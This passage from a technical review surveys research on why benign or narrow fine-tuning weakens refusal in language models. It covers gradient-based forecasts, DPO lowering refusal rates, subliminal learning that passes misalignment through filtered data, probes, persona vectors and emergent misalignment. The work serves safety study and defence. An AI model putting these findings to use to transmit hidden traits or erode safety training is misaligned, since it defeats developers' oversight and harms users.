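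Training on 5,000 examples instead of 100 usually did no further damage to safety, which adding up per-example forecasts would not predict. The larger dataset also reduced the models' general ability. The original Llama's score on MMLU fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A model this damaged may also be worse at writing harmful answers.

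Training Llama on 100 low-conflict examples still raised harmful compliance above 50%, though random examples raised it further. When low-conflict examples were chosen with another research group's selection method, the rates were 62% to 71%, and in one of the three comparisons with that method they did more damage than random ones. Guo and colleagues write that high-conflict examples damaged safety to a similar degree, but they give no rates for them. They conclude that gradient conflict affects how severe the damage is but isn't necessary for it.

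The conclusion that conflict isn't necessary seems right, but the experiment is a weak test of gradient forecasts. The first selection method, as the paper describes it, ranks examples only by their match with harmful answers. He and colleagues had already found that the examples ranked lowest by that measure were dangerous, with a harmful compliance rate of 53.1%. The score that worked for them also subtracted the match with safe answers, and Guo and colleagues don't report testing it.

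Random examples also did much more damage in these experiments than in He and colleagues', although both groups trained for five passes through 100 examples at the same learning rate and batch size. Training on random Alpaca examples led to 75.4% harmful compliance in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 13.0% in He and colleagues' Llama-2-7B-Chat. Differences in the requests and judges may account for part of the gap. When random data does that much damage, even a correct ranking may not identify a safe subset.

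The training method mattered more than the choice of examples. With LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, harmful compliance in the Llama models was between 2.4% and 24.5% after 100 Alpaca examples, and between 31.2% and 58.8% after 5,000. In the original Llama, the first 100 examples lowered harmful compliance from 6.2% to 2.4%. An optimiser that favours flat regions of the loss helped less, with harmful compliance between 42.1% and 77.6% after 100 examples.

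### Did alignment leave safety sharp or flat?

Guo and colleagues offer an alternative to gradient conflict that uses the Fisher matrix. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, the Fisher matrix's largest eigenvalue, which they call sharpness, rose 11.2-fold for safety but only 1.2-fold for science questions in the output matrix of the final feed-forward layer. In the middle layers, the safety eigenvalues kept falling. Guo and colleagues infer that fine-tuning disrupts a late "routing" step, which turns the model's recognition of a harmful request into a refusal.

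In Springer and colleagues' theory, by contrast, the curvature is already sharp at the aligned weights, before any fine-tuning. That is hard to reconcile with the roughly 100-fold drop in the largest eigenvalues that Guo and colleagues measured after safety training. If curvature along the important directions is 100 times smaller, the quadratic formula predicts 100 times less damage from a given update. In that case, curvature at the aligned weights can't explain why refusal breaks so easily, unless it rises quickly during fine-tuning.

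Low curvature may only reflect how certain a model is to refuse. That is especially likely here, because Guo and colleagues took the 100 harmful requests for these measurements from the same set they had used for safety training. In the two-opening example, the gradient of a refusal's log-probability with respect to the margin is 1 − p, and a Fisher estimate based on refusals uses the square of that gradient. If the margin falls from 6 to 4.8, the estimate rises 11-fold, but the model still refuses 99% of the time. The sharpening might therefore result from weaker refusal rather than cause it, although this wouldn't explain why the middle layers became flatter.

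A gradient forecast should target the refusal margin because, at the aligned weights, the gradient of the refusal probability is close to zero, while the margin can still distinguish examples.

Guo and colleagues also tried to locate the damage by activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one model into another during a run. They copied the state just before the first answer token, one layer at a time, between the safety-trained Llama and its fine-tuned version. Copying the final layer's state from the safe model restored 96.9% of the lost refusal margin, and copying in the other direction made the safe model's margin negative.

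This is weaker evidence for the final layer having a special role than it seems. Only a normalisation step and the output matrix come after that layer, so copying its state has to transfer nearly all of the next-token scores, wherever in the network the change began. The smaller effects at earlier layers are more informative because they suggest that the difference builds up with depth.

The recovery experiments support the claim that much of the safety training survives benign fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, training on ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to zero. After 5,000 benign examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Starting the response with a refusal phrase, without changing any weights, cut harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama with the most safety training and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 safety examples.

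### Refusal training that weakens refusal

Training a model explicitly to prefer refusals can also make it refuse less. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimisation (DPO) in *Unintentional Unalignment*. DPO shows a model two answers to a prompt and widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. The gap can grow while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability falls faster. The lost probability then goes to other answers.

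Let g₊ and g₋ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A DPO step moves the weights along g₊ − g₋, so the preferred answer's log-probability changes in proportion to

g₊·(g₊ − g₋) = ‖g₊‖² − g₊·g₋.

A DPO step lowers the preferred response's log-probability if g₊·g₋ is larger than ‖g₊‖². Suppose the model has two similar refusals, a preferred one with gradient g₊ = (1, 0) and a rejected one with gradient g₋ = (2, 1), and a harmful answer with gradient (−1, 0). A step of 0.1 along g₊ − g₋ = (−1, −1) lowers the preferred refusal's log-probability by 0.1 and the rejected one's by 0.3. The gap between them grows by 0.2, as DPO is meant to do, but the harmful answer's log-probability rises by 0.1.

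Reversals like this happened in experiments that each used a single prompt and one-token answers. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No", averaged over ten prompts, fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely.

They then used DPO to strengthen refusal in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe request in the training set. Refusals counted as better than compliant answers, and a reward model broke ties. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals. After training, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on held-out requests.

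To find the responsible examples, Razin and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which training can move each hidden vector freely. If h₊ and h₋ are the sums of the final hidden vectors along the two answers, their score is

h₊·h₋ − ‖h₊‖².

The score is the formula for the change in the preferred answer's likelihood, with the sign reversed and hidden vectors in place of gradients, so a high score predicts that the preferred answer will become less likely. Computing it takes one forward pass through the data and no gradients. The derivation also replaces coefficients that change during training with 1, since most of them were found to be positive.

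Razin and colleagues tested the score by training models on sets of 512 examples from five points in its ranking of UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. Ranking the sets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by the change in the preferred answers' log-probability. Simpler measures of similarity between the preferred and rejected answers, such as the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, did not predict the changes.

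On the refusal data, pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to score higher than mixed pairs. Training on either only pairs with two refusals or only pairs with two compliant answers lowered the refusal rate. Training on only the 5% of examples with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates, and raised them more than using all the data with an added loss term that directly rewards the preferred answers. Using less data can't fully explain the improvement, because less training would at most have left refusal where it started.

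Ren and Sutherland describe a related squeezing effect, in which pushing down one answer raises another, though they say the probability goes mainly to whichever answer was already most likely. Razin and colleagues found that the probability can go to answers with the opposite meaning.

### Imitating a teacher with the same starting weights

A gradient argument can also predict the direction of a change without reference to what the training data mean. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a copy of the model on these numbers, without the instruction. The copy came to prefer owls too, although the researchers had filtered out any references to owls. Misaligned models passed on misalignment in the same way.

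They also proved a theorem about one small step of imitation. Teacher and student start from the same weights θ₀, and the teacher then receives a small update Δ_T. Let J contain the gradients of the model's outputs on the imitation data, at θ₀. To first order, the teacher's outputs on these data change by JΔ_T. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its update is

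Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T,

and therefore

Δ_S·Δ_T = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0.

The student cannot move away from the teacher, whatever the data. If Δ_T came from a gradient step on some loss for the teacher, the same inner product implies that the student's step can't increase that loss, to first order. For example, suppose the output on the data has gradient (0.6, 0.8) and Δ_T = (0.1, 0). The teacher's output changes by 0.06, and with η = 1 the student moves by (0.036, 0.048). The student moves 0.036 in the teacher's direction, about a third of the teacher's 0.1, and 0.048 perpendicular to it.

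The theorem gives no minimum for the size of the effect. If the teacher's update doesn't change its outputs on the imitation data, JΔ_T is zero and nothing transfers. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that the guarantee covers only the first step. A larger teacher update has a clearer effect on the outputs at first, but the student may pick up a smaller share of it over many steps.

If the student starts from different weights from the teacher, its gradients differ from J, and the gap between the two models' outputs includes their initial difference, so Δ_S·Δ_T can have either sign. Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights.

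### From one step to many

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests whether the one-step argument explains a full training run. Its small image network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify handwritten digits. The student started from the same weights and was trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. On average over 100 runs, the student then classified 55.3% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% by chance.

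The student's imitation gradient had an average cosine of only 0.0075 with the gradient of the digit-classification loss, but their inner product was positive on 78% of steps. Removing the part of the imitation gradient that matched the classification gradient whenever the inner product was positive reduced accuracy to 10.1%, while imitation of the three outputs progressed as before. First-order effects therefore drove the transfer in this network, and higher-order effects alone could not produce it. Tiny predicted changes at each step can add up to a large change if their sign is consistent. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) states that, in general, the student's trait moves towards the teacher's if the summed first-order pushes exceed the summed errors.

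A defence that only weakened the match did not help much. It penalised movement away from the starting model, most strongly in the first pass and gradually less after that. This lowered the average cosine early in training but left accuracy at 49.0%.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) analyse the same experiment using the neural tangent kernel. When the two models share starting weights, the kernel from digit outputs to extra outputs and the kernel from extra outputs to digit outputs multiply to a symmetric matrix of the form MMᵀ, which can't reverse the direction of the teacher's learning. Over many steps the models' gradients diverge and the symmetry becomes only approximate. Their formula also explains why adding more extra outputs increases transfer, since each one can reveal only one direction of change in the hidden layer.

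### Conflicting results in language models

Plain gradient descent, the method in the theorem, often failed to transmit traits in language models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that students trained on number sequences with LoRA and Adam picked up the teacher's favourite animal. Students trained with plain gradient descent did not, although they reached a similar loss. Full fine-tuning didn't transmit the preference on any of three models either. The gradient contained a small component towards the trait, as the theory predicts, but a few LoRA weights with very large gradients dominated the updates under plain gradient descent.

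The theorem doesn't strictly cover these experiments, because the teacher differs from the student only in having an instruction in its prompt. Their weights are the same, so Δ_T is zero. Blank and colleagues found that the instruction acts much like adding a fixed vector to the model's activations, and that training teaches the student a similar vector. This allowed them to predict which traits would transfer. Across 16 animals, how strongly the vector alone shifted the model's preference had a correlation of 0.75 with how strongly the student acquired that preference.

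The effect also depends on settings that the one-step theorem leaves out. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. When tested with the same system prompt as in training, the student mentioned wolves in 1.0% of its answers about its favourite animal at LoRA rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. With an empty system prompt, the rank-32 student's rate was 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% baseline. A refusal test could similarly miss a change if it uses a different prompt from the fine-tuning data.

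Later results conflict on whether teacher and student must share their starting weights. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student became better at counting letters by training on unrelated answers from a Qwen teacher that had learned the skill. A Nemotron student trained on a Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control without the skilled teacher. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between base models with different starting weights, training text, sizes and architectures. It also finds that neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimiser like Adam is necessary for transfer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that preference data selected by how a prompt shifts the teacher's answers can pass a trait to different student models.

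None of this contradicts the theorem, which proves that shared weights are sufficient for the first step to go in the right direction but doesn't prove that they are necessary. Models that learned from similar text may have similar enough gradients for some traits to transfer. Consistent with this, the examples that He and colleagues identified using Llama-2's gradients also weakened refusal in Gemma.

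The most direct evidence about safety comes from Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They trained models of 7 to 14 billion weights on narrow misaligned data, used them as teachers, and trained students from the same starting models on benign prompts. Misalignment passed to the students even when they wrote all the answers themselves and the teacher only supplied probabilities for the tokens they had chosen. Filtering the teacher's text can't prevent this, because in this case the students don't train on text written by the teacher.

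Askin and colleagues found that the choice of data controlled how much misalignment passed to the student, while the teacher determined which kinds of task and topic showed it most strongly. The one-step formula Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T has a similar structure, since the data enter through J and the teacher through Δ_T. But J also affects the direction of the student's update, so the formula doesn't predict such a clear division in general.

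### Why a correct ranking can miss the damage

The scores that ranked training examples successfully compared the right pair of answers. He et al.'s score failed when it considered only harmful answers and worked once it also included refusals. DPO widens the gap between two answers, but when both are refusals, that gap is not the refusal margin, which can shrink as the gap grows.

A ranking also says nothing about damage that all the candidate examples have in common. Take the earlier test set whose margins have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. Suppose that any 100 benign examples lower every margin by some shared amount, and that choosing examples by gradient changes this fall by 2 in either direction:

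| Shared fall in margin | Safest subset | Random subset | Most harmful subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6% | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| 7 | 30.9% | 69.1% | 93.3% |

The entries are harmful compliance rates. The ranking is equally accurate in both rows, but the subset it selects is safe to train on only in the first row. The Llama-2 experiments by He and colleagues look more like the first row, and the Llama-3.1 experiments by Guo and colleagues look more like the second.

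To predict the shared fall, a forecast would have to keep the gradients' lengths and use the real optimiser's steps. None of these refusal studies compared such a forecast with the measured change in margin. He and colleagues' averages suggest that similarity to harmful answers wouldn't be enough to predict even the direction of the change. Random examples had a cosine of about −0.04 with harmful answers, which predicts that training on the random examples would make harmful answers less likely. Instead, this training raised harmful compliance from zero to 13.0%.

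## What many fine-tuned models and their training runs show

Gradient-based forecasts use the training examples and the starting weights, but two runs that share both can still end with different refusal rates. Cao and colleagues measured this variation across 138 fine-tunes. They trained eight chat models of 8 to 32 billion weights with LoRA on five benign datasets, using three random seeds for each combination. They also fine-tuned all the weights of two of the models on three of the datasets.

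### What the dataset predicts

Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca teach a model to follow instructions, while GSM8K and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, each train it on one kind of task. Harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in all 24 LoRA runs on Alpaca, 21 of 24 on Dolly and 18 of 24 on Code-Alpaca. It rose that much in only three GSM8K runs, all with OLMo-2-13B, and in no MedQA run. Predicting a rise of this size for the three instruction datasets and not for the other two would have been right for 108 of the 120 LoRA runs.

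The size of the rise is much harder to predict from the dataset. These are harmful compliance rates after fine-tuning:

| Model and data | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 59.0% | 34.4% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 57.6% | 34.0% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, Code-Alpaca | 13.2% | 35.8% | 10.1% |
| OLMo-2-13B, GSM8K | 25.0% | 24.3% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 24.7% | 26.4% | 25.7% |

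The gap between the highest and lowest seeds had a median of 5 points and a maximum of 26. Any forecast based only on the model and the dataset is the same for all three seeds, so for Llama on Alpaca, even the best such forecast would be off by 12 points on two of the runs.

Some of this spread may be predictable. In four of the eight models, the three seeds ranked in the same order on Alpaca as on Dolly, and chance would produce only one or two matches. A seed usually sets the random starting values of LoRA's A matrix. Since B starts at zero, the first step can change the weights only along the rows of A, so some seeds may start with directions that affect refusal more. The matching order was found by looking through published results, so it needs to be tested on new data.

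### Reading harmfulness from hidden states

A model that stops refusing may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them and answer the harmful ones anyway. To test which, Cao and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer of each aligned model, using 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests. Each probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, with weights chosen to give harmful requests high scores and harmless ones low scores. The researchers then applied each model's probes, unchanged, to every fine-tuned version of that model.

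They measured the scores at the last token of the request and at the last token of the chat template, the fixed formatting between the request and the answer. The model computes the first token of its answer at the second position. At each position they calculated the separation, which is the distance between the average scores for harmful and harmless requests, relative to the spread of the scores. Retention is the separation after fine-tuning divided by the separation before.

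At the request's last token, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including a Ministral-8B fine-tune that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the template's last token, median retention was 0.38 in the models whose harmful compliance had risen by at least 10 points, and 0.87 in the others. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while harmless requests had not moved. Across all models, retention at this token had a rank correlation of −0.87 with the rise in harmful compliance.

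The reading ranks fine-tunes well, but it doesn't give the size of the change. Two Ministral fine-tunes with harmful compliance of 46% and 92% had retention of 0.48 and 0.45. Retention levels also differ between models. Five Gemma fine-tunes that raised compliance by at most 8 points retained only 0.42 to 0.50, less than Qwen3-32B retained in any run. The ranking itself depends partly on the easy distinction between runs that weakened refusal and runs that didn't. Among the nine Llama LoRA runs that weakened it, the rank correlation between compliance and retention is only about −0.4.

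Cao and colleagues also took readings during the 40 LoRA runs that used seed 0. These are medians for the 22 that ended with weakened refusal:

| Training step | Retention at the template's last token | Rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 points |
| 25 | 0.50 | 9 points |
| 50 | 0.46 | 18 points |
| 100 | 0.46 | 20 points |
| 200 | 0.45 | 22 points |

After 25 of the 200 steps, half the separation was gone, but compliance had risen by less than half of its eventual increase. This fits the S-shaped relation between scores and rates, in which margins can fall a long way before many answers change. Multiplying the early change in retention by eight to forecast the end of the run would give an absurd retention of −3.

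The reading works better as an early warning. After 25 steps, in seven of the eight models, every run that would later weaken refusal had lower retention than every run that wouldn't. But in most of these models, sorting the runs by whether they train on instruction data or task data gives the same two groups without any training.

### What a probe can show about causes

A probe shows what someone could read from a hidden state, which may not be what the model uses. The request readings make it unlikely that fine-tuning erased the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, but they don't establish that later layers still rely on it. (The probes also did less well on requests from new sources. There, median retention at the request was 0.84 in the models with weakened refusal.)

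The model computes its first answer token from the state at the template's last token, so the probe's reading there inevitably correlates somewhat with refusal. On the aligned models, this probe also flagged 47% to 83% of a set of harmless requests written to look harmful. It seems to detect a coming refusal more than harm, so the fall in its reading may be an early sign of weaker refusal rather than its cause. Refitting the probes on the fine-tuned models raised the median retention of the separation from 0.38 to 0.67, so part of the information had moved to other directions.

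Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. Testing for causation would involve pushing the hidden states back along the probe's direction and checking whether refusals return. Guo and colleagues restored most of a lost refusal margin by patching, but copying a whole hidden state can't show which direction in it mattered.

Probe scores show that the effect of an update varies between requests. The aligned model's scores barely predicted which requests a fine-tuned model would answer. They ranked an answered request and a refused one correctly 45% to 68% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, compared with 70% to 96% for scores from the fine-tuned model itself. If fine-tuning lowered every margin equally, the aligned model's scores should have predicted better, because the requests nearest the boundary would be answered first. After one Alpaca run, the score for a request for tools to scrape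 email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01, while the score for a request about stealing personal information moved from 0.97 to 0.99. On this scale, 1 is the aligned model's average for harmful requests and 0 is its average for harmless ones. A probe score is only a stand-in for the margin, but if margins change this unevenly, a forecast that uses only the average fall would fail.

### Persona vectors

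Other researchers have used directions in activations to track broader traits. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which they computed by prompting a model to show a trait, then to suppress it, and taking the difference between the activations. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), they did this for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and found that the vectors could predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produced. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar link in models trained to turn evil when a trigger appears. Movement along the evil vector and evil behaviour both stayed near baseline without the trigger and rose with it.

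These results support only half of a linear account of weight updates. Let v be the persona vector and h the activation. The shift along v is

s = v·(h_after − h_before).

A first-order forecast would replace the difference in h with the gradient of h times Δθ. The measured s also includes every nonlinear effect of Δθ on the activations, so it can track a trait closely even when a first-order forecast of s would fail.

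Strong trait training also makes correlation easy to achieve. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised the expression of trained traits from 4–34% to 89–100%. A vector that only separates such models from the originals will correlate with the trait, even if it can't rank milder cases. The paper also found signs that persona vectors overlap with refusal. Steering along them mostly made models safer, except when steering on sycophancy in Llama.

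A harder task is to forecast traits from the training data before fine-tuning. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, average the hidden states of the training examples at each layer, multiply the result by a strength α, and add it to the original model's activations while it answers test questions. The first four datasets below carry hidden preferences, and the rates show how often Qwen3-14B named the preferred item. The last four rates are for unsafe answers:

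| Training data | Before | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Instructions that mention safety | 40.8% | 47.3% | 41.9% |
| Instructions that don't | 40.8% | 52.1% | 44.9% |
| Secure code | 40.8% | 45.1% | 47.9% |
| Insecure code | 40.8% | 44.9% | 45.4% |

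The forecast predicted the correct direction of change for seven of the eight datasets, but the sizes it predicted were unreliable. It also ranked the two code datasets as the least damaging to safety when they were the most damaging. These results overstate how accurately a developer could forecast, because the researchers tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result as the forecast.

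### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to unrelated questions. This effect of narrow training is called emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

Emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusal because the model gives harmful answers to harmless questions. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct but saw no strong change on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. Predicting one of these effects successfully is therefore weak evidence that the same reasoning will predict the other.

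How often misalignment appears depends on the model, the test and the seed. Betley and colleagues saw misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, compared training on insecure and secure code in 12 open models with two seeds each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three other models did with one seed.

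### A straight line between domains

If a model learns to give unsafe medical advice, how unsafe will its advice on other subjects be? Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion weights on unsafe or sycophantic advice, varying the learning rate, the length of training and other settings. They measured the rate of the trained behaviour in the training domain, p₁, and in another domain, p₂. For each pair of domains, the results from all five models lay close to one line:

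Φ⁻¹(p₂) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p₁),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and α and β are constants for that pair.

A linear account of margins predicts such a line. Suppose that the margins in favour of a safe answer follow a bell curve in each domain, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. Suppose also that training lowers them by k₁s and k₂s, where s grows as training goes on. Then

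Φ⁻¹(p₁) = (k₁s − μ₁)/σ₁ and Φ⁻¹(p₂) = (k₂s − μ₂)/σ₂.

Eliminating s gives a straight line with slope k₂σ₁/(k₁σ₂). For example, if both domains start with a mean margin of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, and the second domain's mean margin shifts half as far as the first's, then the second has an unsafe rate of 6.7% when the first reaches 50%, and 22.7% when the first reaches 93.3%.

This explanation is an inference, and Mukherjee and colleagues did not measure margins. It requires the two shifts to stay proportional to each other, but s could be any function of the weight update. The line therefore doesn't show that half an update has half the effect.

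The line can predict the sizes of effects at least roughly. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted it on four models and used it to predict rates in the fifth. It explained a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. One clear failure was OLMo-3-7B, whose slope from sports to medical advice was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. The method also needs the rate in the training domain after fine-tuning, so it can't make forecasts before fine-tuning.

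The slope depends on which layers are trained. Training only the first three layers on medical advice gave a slope of 0.63 for do-it-yourself advice, and training only the last three gave 0.37. Two updates can therefore produce the medical behaviour equally well but spread it to other subjects by different amounts.

### Late and sudden changes during training

Schreiber and Goldstein found that broad misalignment appeared late. In DeepSeek-V3.1 with one seed, it was still undetectable after 8 of 40 steps, when the model had learned 93% of the insecure-code task. Alignment then worsened quickly. Across the seven runs that became misaligned, the last safe checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36.

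If the gradients stayed fixed, training should have some broad effect from the first step. But Schreiber and Goldstein looked for statistically significant differences in 720 scored answers per model, so they could easily have missed a small early change. The delay before they detected a broad effect makes it risky to extrapolate linearly from early behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the underlying scores changed suddenly.

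Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for a sudden change in the weights themselves. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a single rank-1 LoRA, in which B is one column and A one row, and reported a sharp transition to misalignment together with an abrupt turn in the path of the LoRA's vectors. The measure of turning, as Rao and colleagues describe it, compares a vector with its values five steps earlier and five steps later:

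cosine of (v_{t−5} − v_t) and (v_{t+5} − v_t).

The cosine is −1 on a straight path, 0 at a right-angled turn and +1 if the path doubles back. For example, if the vector moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), subtracting the middle point from the other two gives (−1, 0) and (0, 1), so the cosine is 0. A forecast made before that turn would get the final direction wrong.

Rao and colleagues trained one model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The measure spiked around step 200 of the first phase, but misalignment rose at a different time. In later phases, the measure had several peaks and troughs whether misalignment was rising or falling. This is one model and one dataset, but it is enough to doubt that a turn in the weights reliably marks the onset of misalignment.

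The researchers also found that a difference in answer length explained an apparent sudden recovery. Forty examples of safe advice had seemed to realign the model, which then resisted further risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, risky training could misalign the model again.

### One shared direction, or several

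If different harmful datasets push a model along the same direction, a forecast could track that one direction. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, found such a direction in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They computed it from a model misaligned by training on bad medical advice, subtracting its average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. Soligo and Turner's post about the work reports that adding this direction to the original model produced up to 50% misaligned answers. In a model trained on extreme-sports advice, removing a direction extracted from the medical model cut misalignment from 20.2% to 4.5%.

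But the vector written by a rank-1 adapter that also caused misalignment had a cosine of only 0.04 with this direction. Two random vectors of the same width typically have a cosine of about 0.014, so the two were almost unrelated. Steering the original model with each vector separately produced changes in later layers that had a cosine of 0.42 with each other.

Soligo and Turner suggest that nonlinearities make the two vectors converge, but a linear map could do the same. For example, if a later layer computes x + y, the perpendicular inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give 1. A low cosine between two updates is therefore compatible with a linear account, but the cosine doesn't show whether the updates have similar effects.

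The direction is also less universal than those results suggest. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted it from versions of Olmo-3.1-32B trained on different data. The average cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the model's own direction lowered it to 1.3%. A defence built from one dataset could therefore worsen misalignment caused by another.

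Soligo and colleagues also split one update into parts. In a model with nine rank-1 adapters, they found that six contributed to general misalignment and two to misalignment in medical contexts. Steering with subsets of the adapters supported these different roles. The effects look additive, but a direct test would compare the combined effect of the two groups with the sum of their separate effects.

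### Why narrow training has broad effects

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), from the same group, found that a model could learn to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned more broadly, but only when training penalised changes to its answers elsewhere. The paper reports that the general solution, in which the misalignment spreads beyond medical advice, achieved lower loss and was more robust to perturbations.

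A first-order account explains part of this preference. If a move of length 1 along a general direction lowers the loss by 2, and a move of the same length along a narrow direction lowers it by 1, gradient descent starts out twice as fast along the general direction. It doesn't explain why the general solution is more robust to perturbations, since that depends on curvature.

The kernel account also predicts that answers should change most for questions whose gradients overlap with those of the training examples. Li, Dai and colleagues tested a similar prediction by measuring, for 822 prompts, how far the original model's activation was from its average activation on the training prompts. After training, answers to nearer prompts tended to be more evil, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

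The inner product of a prompt's hidden vector with an average over training prompts equals the average of its inner products with each of them. So their measure resembles the part of the kernel that Tomihari and Sato call P, apart from normalisation and the choice of layer. The researchers averaged groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the best layer, which makes the correlation look stronger than it would for single prompts. Distance also failed to predict how evilness changed when they added random tokens to a prompt (correlations between −0.06 and −0.12). In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), activations from before fine-tuning likewise explained only 20% to 50% of the differences in alignment scores between questions.

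### A persona subspace that existed before fine-tuning

The general direction may be efficient because the model already has it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors from early in OLMo-3-7B's pretraining still steer the finished chat model. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for shared structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. Nadaf ran the model on the same answers under two sets of instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activations gave four main directions for each of four subjects, and these overlapped by 51% between subjects, compared with 0.08% for random subspaces.

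Nadaf also ran a gradient forecast much like the direct test of the linear theory. It predicts the change in M, the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one, by taking the inner product of M's gradient with the first Adam step on the training data. Across 75 groups of prompts, the forecast had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual change in M, up to 375 steps later.

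This is good evidence that first-order reasoning can rank prompts by how much fine-tuning will affect them. First-order reasoning is much worse at ranking datasets. The forecast was slightly higher for insecure code than for the same code labelled as educational, and higher still for harmless chat. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version.

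Scaling the forecast by the number of training steps also doesn't predict how large the change will be. The change per unit of forecast was almost the same at step 375 as at step 20, whereas multiplying the first step's effect by the number of steps would predict about 19 times as much at step 375.

Removing the persona subspace from the activations throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace left them at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained to give, so the intervention may have kept it from learning anything from the training data. Removing the same subspace from the gradients of the matrices that write to those activations had no effect (26.6% compared with 26.7%). An activation depends on the weights of every earlier layer, so blocking one direction in a few matrices probably left other ways to produce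 the same activations.

Finally, Nadaf added the updates from four harmful datasets, which allows a test of superposition. One dataset alone raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by about 118 natural-log units on average (inferred from a threshold that Nadaf set at 40% of this average). Four such effects would add up to about 470, but the merged model's rise was 115.6. A log-probability can't go above zero, so some of the shortfall could come from answers that were already close to that limit. Training one model on a mixture of the four datasets produced a rise of 128.2, and training on a mixture of benign data produced 115.2, so most of the rise didn't depend on harmful content.

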